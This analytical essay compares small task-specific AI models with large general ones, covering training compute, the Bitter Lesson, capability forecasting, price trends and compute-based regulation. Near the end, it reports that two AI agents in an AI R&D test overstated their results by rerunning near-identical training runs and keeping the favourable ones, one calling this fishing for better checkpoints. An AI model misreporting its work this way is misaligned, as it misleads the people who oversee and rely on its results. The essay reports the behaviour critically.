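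Too little data can also limit a model before its size does. Roye-Azar and colleagues stopped one ARC network after 2,500 of roughly 778,000 training steps, when it had seen no altered copies of the puzzles. It scored 92% on the training data but solved only 0.38% of the test puzzles, so it had mostly memorised. When a program can keep writing new problems, a network rarely sees the same one twice, so memorising helps it little. Arunkumar and colleagues raised their model's score from 69% to 92% by going from 148 examples to 2,000, without changing the model's size.

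### Costs that a parameter count leaves out

The ARC network's count of 7 million parameters covers only the part that all puzzles share, not the puzzle labels. Jolicoeur-Martineau gave each copy of a puzzle a label made of 512 numbers. With 960 puzzles and 1,000 copies of each, the labels contain up to 490 million numbers. Training adjusts these too, so they are parameters by the usual definition. Roye-Azar and colleagues suspect that much of the network's capacity is in the labels.

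McGovern (2025), in *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models*, found that adapting such a network to new contest puzzles required changing the shared parameters as well as the labels. McGovern also tried several network sizes to see which used computing power most efficiently, but reached no firm conclusion.

Voting multiplies the time each answer takes, but the ARC network can still use it because each pass is so fast. One pass takes 32 milliseconds on an H100, so voting over 1,000 copies takes 32 seconds. Roye-Azar and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the puzzles, and it took 4.2 seconds per attempt, so the same vote would take 70 minutes.

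The same is true of repeated attempts at Sudoku. *Resample the Answer* (2026) measures their compute in standard passes of 16 improvement steps, so K runs of D steps use K × D/16 passes. A hundred runs of 64 steps use 400 passes, or about 1.6 × 10^14 operations based on Davis and colleagues' estimate for a single pass. Kimi K3 uses as many operations to write fewer than 800 tokens.

The compute needed to make training data varies far more. AlphaGeometry's theorems took 7.2 million worker-hours to generate, while the main Lyapunov training set took about 220 processor-hours. Using a teacher model adds the compute needed to run it and, on a strict accounting, a share of the compute used to train it.

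Expert time is harder to count. In its review of the 2025 contest, ARC Prize (2025) calls collecting domain knowledge and building verifiers "relatively expensive and specialized work". Someone had to design the geometry language, prove that the Lyapunov generator works and write the financial questions. Parameter counts and computing bills don't include this work, which may be the largest cost for a company with a new task.

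### How much computation went into 7 million parameters

Jolicoeur-Martineau trained the ARC network on four H100 processors for about three days, or 259,200 seconds. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations per second at the precision usual in training. Assuming that the run used 40% of this, the total was

4 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 259,200 ≈ 4 × 10^20 FLOP.

DeepSeek trained its general model V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, so the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D gives 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. V3 therefore used about 8,000 times as much training compute in total. The comparison per parameter depends on which parameters one counts:

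| Parameters counted | ARC network, FLOP per parameter | DeepSeek-V3, FLOP per parameter | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC's shared network; all of V3 | 5.9 × 10^13 | 4.9 × 10^12 | 12 |
| ARC's shared network; V3's active parameters | 5.9 × 10^13 | 8.9 × 10^13 | 0.7 |
| ARC's network and labels; all of V3 | 8.3 × 10^11 | 4.9 × 10^12 | 0.17 |

By the usual parameter counts of 7 million and 671 billion, the small network had roughly ten times as much training per parameter as the large one. Including the labels in the count reverses this result, so the ratio is weak evidence.

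The assumption that the run used 40% of the processors' capacity is probably a little high. The network's batch size, the number of passes per training step and the schedule of 778,000 steps imply roughly 2–3 × 10^20 FLOP, which would be 20–30% of capacity.

Comparing the ARC network with a language model of the same size is more robust. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter, a language model with 7 million parameters would need about 6 × 10^15 FLOP to train. The ARC network is just as small, but its training used tens of thousands of times as much compute. At $3 per processor-hour, that run would cost about $860. Vakde's small transformer later reached the same score for 67 cents, so not all of that training was necessary.

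### Two readings of the "Bitter Lesson"

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues that general methods that make use of computation eventually win "by a large margin". Researchers tend to plan as if computing power were fixed, so they build their own knowledge into their systems. This helps at first, but computation keeps getting cheaper, and search and learning overtake the hand-built knowledge in slightly longer than a typical research project takes. Sutton's examples include chess, where deep search beat programs based on human understanding, and Go, where learning from self-play later did the same.

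The argument is about methods and computation, not the number of parameters, so a tiny network that runs in a loop and trains for three days on four fast processors is not a counterexample just because it is tiny. Whether it counts as one depends on how much of its skill people built in.

The geometry system relied most on built-in knowledge, in the form of its deduction engine. The Sudoku network has fixed links between cells, and both kinds of puzzle network depend on symmetries that people specified. Sutton lists symmetries among the things researchers should not build in, though he accepts that modern vision networks use "certain kinds of invariances". The Lyapunov generator builds in a theorem about what a solution looks like. The Lean provers relied least on built-in knowledge, since they improved mostly by attempting proofs and learning from the ones that passed.

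These cases can be read as evidence against Sutton's argument. People with some knowledge of the problem and a few processors beat models that took thousands of times as much computation to train. HAGeo's hand-written heuristics solved more geometry problems than AlphaGeometry's trained model. A company with a fixed task may only need a lead of a year or two.

The cases can also be read as supporting Sutton's argument, because most of the leads were short. AlphaGeometry 2 beat both of those geometry systems with more data and more search, although its faster engine was also hand-built. In programming, o3 outperformed o1-ioi, which used a hand-made strategy, and Claude Fable 5 proves theorems without a small specialised prover. Sutton says that built-in knowledge helps in the short term, so an early win for a small model doesn't contradict his argument.

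The second reading fits more of the cases. But human knowledge about how to check a solution has kept its value better than knowledge about how to find one. Claude Fable 5 still needs Lean, and the best-documented ARC systems still test their programs on the demonstrations. Chess and Go also have a built-in check, because their rules decide who has won. The general models that won gold at the 2025 mathematical olympiad are an exception, since they apparently wrote their proofs without a formal checker.

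### When a large model loses because of its instructions

A large model's failure also doesn't prove that it lacks an ability. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) tested 31 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters on 1,485 standard problems. On 115 of them, small models did better on average than large ones. Hakim suspected that the large models made errors because they wrote too much, and retested seven of the models on these 115 problems with a limit on answer length, such as 50 words for mathematics.

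The four large models improved from 40.2% to 66.5%, while the three small ones fell from 84.4% to 81.3%. The ranking reversed on two of the five problem sets. The small models went from leading by 13.1 points to trailing by 7.7 on school mathematics, and from leading by 27.3 points to trailing by 15.9 on science.

These reversals rest on only 13 mathematics problems and 11 science problems. A lead of 7.7 points on 13 problems is a difference of one problem. Hakim also chose problems on which the large models had done badly, partly by bad luck, so almost any change of instructions would have given them a chance to do better. Repeating the original instructions would have reproduced the same unlucky answers, because the models always chose their most probable next token. Hakim did not test the limit on the other 1,370 problems, where it might have made answers worse. He also acknowledges choosing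 large models that were especially prone to long answers, which makes the reported improvement an upper bound.

Arunkumar and colleagues provide better evidence because they did not select problems based on earlier failures. On the same 120 requests, adding one sentence that told the model to drop any fact it did not need raised Haiku 4.5 from 58% to 75% and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite from 16% to 43%. Claude Sonnet 5 stayed at about 50% because it answered 55 requests in ordinary prose instead of the fixed format the test required, and the software recorded those answers as empty. On the other 65, it was right 92% of the time even without the extra sentence.

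As in the tool-selection test, training gives a model an advantage by teaching it the form of answer the testers expect. In a fairer test, the testers would first improve the general model's instructions using a separate set of practice problems.

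## What the cases imply for forecasts of where capability will appear

Forecasters of AI often start from training compute because it has grown steadily for years and is fairly easy to project. Someone who followed only the largest general models in 2023 would have had little reason to expect a near-gold score in olympiad geometry in January 2024, since GPT-4 solved none of the problems. A system with a 151-million-parameter language model achieved that score first, and general models reached the same standard 18 months later. A forecast based on general models would therefore have been late but not useless, and the length of the delay depends on the task.

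### How a forecast from training compute works

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, by a research group that tracks trends in AI, states the premise in one sentence: "Compute scaling is the key to AI progress." Epoch AI also counts algorithms and data as crucial. A typical forecast has three steps:

1. Project how fast compute will grow. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put the yearly growth in compute spending at 4 times for Anthropic and 3 times for OpenAI. That money also pays for running models, so it is only a rough guide to the size of the next training run.
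2. Adjust for better algorithms. If researchers need a third as many operations each year to get the same result, a fixed budget goes three times as far. Multiplying the two growth rates gives the growth of "effective compute".
3. Estimate how much effective compute the ability will need. One way is to plot benchmark scores against compute and extend the curve. Another is analogy: in a well-known forecast from 2020, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy based the estimate on comparisons with the human brain.

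Suppose an ability needs R times as much effective compute as today's best model used. If compute grows g-fold a year and algorithms improve a-fold, the wait in years is

T = ln R / ln(g × a).

With R = 1,000, g = 4 and a = 3, the wait is 2.8 years. If R is instead 10,000, the wait is 3.7 years. A tenfold error in R moves the date by only 11 months, which is much of the method's appeal.

The formula treats R as a fixed property of the ability. For reasoning, this means assuming that a puzzle requires a fixed amount of compute however someone formulates it, and that new abilities appear first in the largest training runs, since those are the first to meet any requirement.

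The small models contradict both assumptions on narrow tasks. Training the Tiny Recursive Model on ARC puzzles took about 4 × 10^20 FLOP in 2025. OpenAI had used nearly 800 times as much on GPT-3 in 2020, when the first version of the benchmark was already public. For a network of that design, R was far below 1 for at least five years before anyone built it. Nobody had yet thought of the design, and no projection of compute could have predicted when someone would.

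The cases are consistent with the assumption that general models improve as developers spend more on them. General models caught up with task-specific ones in geometry and formal proof within 18 months. But their developers changed methods as well as budgets, so the gains can't be attributed to compute alone.

Some forecasters extrapolate from results instead of compute. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) lists horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in 2024, 6 hours for GPT-5.2 in 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. On average, the horizon doubled every four to five months.

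This method doesn't require guessing R, but it also tracks only general models. When AlphaGeometry appeared, GPT-4's horizon was 4 minutes, while the IMO gives students an average of an hour and a half per problem. The horizons are also becoming less certain. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in METR's update for late 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the capabilities are getting harder to measure.

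### Who arrived first, and by how long

Protein design is the most recent case of a general model taking on work done by specialised models. One common task is to design a binder, a small protein that sticks to a chosen target, such as a receptor on a cell. The designer needs a three-dimensional shape and a sequence of amino acids that folds into it. RFdiffusion, a specialised model published in 2023, generates the shapes. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's general models can design both shapes and sequences using only reasoning and code, and gave evidence that the designs bind to five targets.

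凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) reports that in the laboratory test of new binders, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes, then specialised models supplied the sequences and chose the candidates. Of the 322 designs tested, 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets. The rate in the original RFdiffusion paper was 19%, but the two figures come from separate experiments. OpenAI's models did better at rewriting the binding loops of six nanobodies (small antibodies), where 128 of 182 new sequences bound. This task is easier because it starts from a molecule that already works.

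The general models may soon take the lead. MotifBench is a computer-scored test of building a protein around a given fragment. An unreleased OpenAI model met the test's requirements with 43.7% of its designs, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion, while GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. But the scores don't establish whether the designs would work in a laboratory, and RFdiffusion was more than three years old at the time of the comparison.

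The table gives the date when each kind of system reached a stated level.

| Task and level | Narrow system | General model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess: beating the world champion | Deep Blue, May 1997 | Not yet | Over 29 years so far |
| Protein design: new binders that work in the laboratory | RFdiffusion, 2023 | GPT-6.2, November 2026, with specialised help | About 3 years, arguably still open |
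| Olympiad geometry: about gold-medal standard | AlphaGeometry, January 2024 | Google's and OpenAI's models, July 2025 | 18 months |
| Formal proof: 86 Putnam problems in Lean | Goedel-Prover-V2, August 2025 | Several, by September 2026 | 13 months at most |
| ARC-AGI-2: 24% | NVARC, late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, late 2025 | About zero |

The levels match only roughly. The general models of July 2025, for instance, had just one geometry problem to solve in that year's olympiad.

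The median lag across the five cases is 18 months. It will stay the same however long the chess and protein leads last, because both have already passed 18 months. But five cases are too few to estimate the median precisely. If they were a random sample, each would have an even chance of falling above or below the true median, and all five would fall on the same side 2 × (1/2)^5 = 6% of the time. The range from the shortest lag to the longest, about zero to more than 29 years, would therefore be a 94% confidence interval for the median.

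The sample also isn't random. These cases are well known because a narrow system did something impressive, and a task that a general model mastered before anyone built a specialist would attract less attention. The more recent leads look shorter, but they would even if nothing had changed, because a lead that began in August 2025 and has already ended can't have lasted more than 16 months. Eighteen months is a reasonable first guess for how long a new lead will last, but it could be off by years.

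### How capability moves down to smaller and cheaper models

Small models also gain abilities after large ones do, and the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score shows how fast this happens. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises Epoch AI's study of five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. For each score, the study identifies the cheapest model that had reached it at each date. The price fell by an average of 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year (0.53^4 ≈ 0.08).

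On GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, a score of 75% cost about 30 cents per question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached it for 0.04 cents. Prices fell faster in mathematics (by a factor of 16 to 19 a year) than in games (7 to 10). They fell fastest just after a model first reached a score, by a factor of 75 a year, and slowed to a factor of 4.7 a year after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability only until competitors match it.

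Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress*, a 2025 study of the same question, cites work in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on the MATH problems but only 3.23-fold on AIME 2024. <br>

*The Price of Progress* also cites an Epoch AI estimate that token prices fall 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* says such figures may be too high because developers increasingly tune their models to the benchmarks and more of the test questions leak into training data over time.

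The sharpest disagreement comes from *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), which presents a price index built from 3,208 models and 86 providers. Quality-adjusted prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. The price per completed task stopped falling, however, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. Leaving out benchmarks with signs of contamination hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it moved the index by 0.49 log points a year.

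Epoch AI's figure applies to a buyer who needs a fixed score and always switches to the cheapest model that reaches it, while Zhu's index covers the market as a whole. In a two-year forecast, a task that costs $10 today would cost 6 cents at Epoch AI's rate and $2.32 at the rate of Zhu's quality-adjusted index.

Lower prices don't always mean smaller models, since chips and software improve too. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, looked at size directly. They trained a series of reference models with 5 million to 828 million parameters and used them to estimate how large a model of that design must be to reach a given score. A model's capability density is then

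density = parameters the reference design would need / parameters the model has.

If a model with 2 billion parameters scores as well as the reference design would with 6 billion, its density is 3. Across 29 open models, the highest density at each date followed

ln(density) = A × t + B,

with A ≈ 0.007 per day. Density therefore doubles every ln 2 / 0.007 ≈ 99 days, or 3.3 months. MiniCPM-1-2.4B, for example, matched Mistral-7B four months later with about a third of the parameters.

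The densing law is based on five benchmarks and a long extrapolation from small reference models. It also fails for factual knowledge. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. At a fixed size, their recall of facts improved by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is indistinguishable from zero, whereas the densing law implies 1.29. A tenfold increase in parameters added about 15 points. This result is better read as a limit on the law than as the refutation the paper claims, since most of Xiao and colleagues' benchmarks test reasoning or programming.

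Specialising can be faster than waiting for density to rise. At the law's rate, the number of parameters needed to match DeepSeek R1 would fall from R1's 671 billion to VibeThinker's 1.5 billion in 29 months (8.8 halvings), or in 15 months if we count only the 37 billion parameters that R1 uses for each token. VibeThinker matched the original R1 on AIME after 10 months, though not on the science questions.

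Ordinary users benefit from the same trend. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less on several measures. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model is six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity, although open-weight models can be very large.

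When an ability appears first in a large general model and later in a small one, a compute forecast can still give the right date for its first appearance, and the forecaster adds perhaps a year for the date when it becomes cheap to use. When a small specialist model has the ability first, the forecast date for first appearance is too late. VibeThinker is an example of the first case and AlphaGeometry of the second, yet people often cite both as the same kind of evidence against scale.

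### A rule for forecasters, and the cases against it

The conditions that the winning small models shared suggest that narrow gains should come early where people can check answers and generate examples, and that general models should lead where the problem itself still has to be found. This rule fits chess, Sudoku and olympiad geometry, but they are a weak test of it because they are the cases that suggested it. Four other cases fit less well.

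General models became good at contest mathematics before small ones did, even though the field has checkable answers and plenty of problems. This is probably because small models such as VibeThinker learned from reasoning that larger models had written. For a small model to come first in a domain, its training examples have to include whatever it needs to imitate, and they have to be available without a large model's help.

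Protein design is an exception to the rule in the opposite direction. Specialist models were years ahead of general ones, even though checking a binder takes a laboratory and no program generates correct examples from scratch. The specialists could learn from a large public collection of protein structures that biologists had measured over decades, so a big enough archive can evidently replace a program that generates examples.

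On one test of program verification, general models went from almost no success to a near-perfect score during 2026, which left small specialists hardly any time to get ahead. This may be the most awkward case, because program verification has a reliable checker and a ready supply of problems, which should have given a specialist an early lead. General models have made similar progress in the card game *Slay the Spire*, which developers can simulate as often as they like. Mantell and Stewart report that the best models went from struggling to winning over 90% of runs at base difficulty in six months.

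ARC-AGI-2 falls between the two halves of the forecasting rule. People can generate puzzles, but each test puzzle has a pattern that the solver must discover. Small task-specific models and large general ones made gains on the benchmark at about the same time. That result fits the rule, but the rule would have given a poor forecast beforehand.

A better version would also account for how far behind general models are on the task today. In January 2024 they scored zero in olympiad geometry, so a specialist had plenty of room to do better. By late 2026 few text-based tasks with checkable answers leave that much room. Specialists probably have the best remaining opportunities in areas such as molecules, where the data isn't text and archives already exist. But these amendments are based on the exceptions themselves, so only new cases can test them.

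The other half of the rule has hardly been tested, because there are many open-ended tasks that neither kind of system can do yet. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a similar gap, with agents now making progress on research tasks whose results are easy to verify but falling short on open-ended research. A specialist can't start on such work until someone decides what to train it to do. This is a good reason to expect general models to succeed at it first, though not to predict when they will.

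### Whether general models will build the small ones

In all the cases so far, people decided to build the specialized models. If general models could define a narrow problem, generate the examples and run the training, the two kinds of model would largely stop competing, because a general model would make a small one when it needed one, much as it can already write a Sudoku solver.

General models already do parts of this work. They wrote training problems for Goedel-Prover-V2 and NVARC, and they help improve how small models are trained. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* notes that four recent improvements in the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, are labelled as having had help from AI systems. But people made some of the deepest contributions, such as Muon, a training method from October 2024 that cut the time by 21%.

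Inventing a new training method is much harder. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of whether a general model can match a recent human invention it has never seen. The invention was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of GPU time and a strong existing method to beat, but no internet access. They had to come up with an idea, program it, run the experiments and interpret the results.

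Neither Sol's method nor Fable 5's came close to SDPO's gain. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of that gain, but it slowed training. At similar running times, it achieved 15%, apparently by copying earlier methods. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

Both models, however, overstated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the favourable ones. Fable 5 described the reruns in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Selecting the best runs can make a useless method look good. The Tiny Recursive Model's Sudoku score varied between runs with a standard deviation of 1.3 points, so the best of ten identical runs would beat the average by about 2 points through luck alone. Anyone who lets an agent build a specialist model should therefore keep a test set that the agent never sees.

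Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the paper's method, apparently from memory, but neither model fully solved the task. This result suggests that agents still have difficulty carrying out a known idea well. It is more relevant to building small models than the failure to invent something, because most of the specialist models in the earlier sections applied known methods to a new problem.

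Similarly, Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports that five models, given 12 hours and access to H100 processors for their experiments, fell short of the target on 25 machine learning research challenges. But models can improve a lot in six months, and Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better than those of a year ago would have.

If agents learn to build specialist models reliably, the number of small models should rise sharply, because the main cost of a specialist is often the staff time needed to prepare it. With that cost reduced, a specialist would pay for itself after far fewer queries. The date of a narrow advance would also depend less on when a person has the right idea and more on how capable the general models are, which compute forecasts try to predict.

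### Rules triggered by training compute

Some laws use training compute to decide which models need special attention. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53 covers developers of models above 10^26. The ARC network used about 25,000 times less compute than the EU threshold. VibeThinker-1.5B's later training used roughly 6 × 10^21 FLOP, assuming that its processors ran at 40% of capacity, which is well over a thousand times less than that threshold. A dangerous specialist model of that size, for example in biology or cybersecurity, would not trigger either threshold, and neither would a small model that had learned a dangerous skill from a large one's outputs. The thresholds still cover the largest general models, which are the most likely to show new open-ended abilities first, and so could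 give regulators some months of warning before those abilities reach cheap hardware. Rules for narrow systems would have to depend on something other than compute, such as what the system can do, what data its developers used or what they sell it for.
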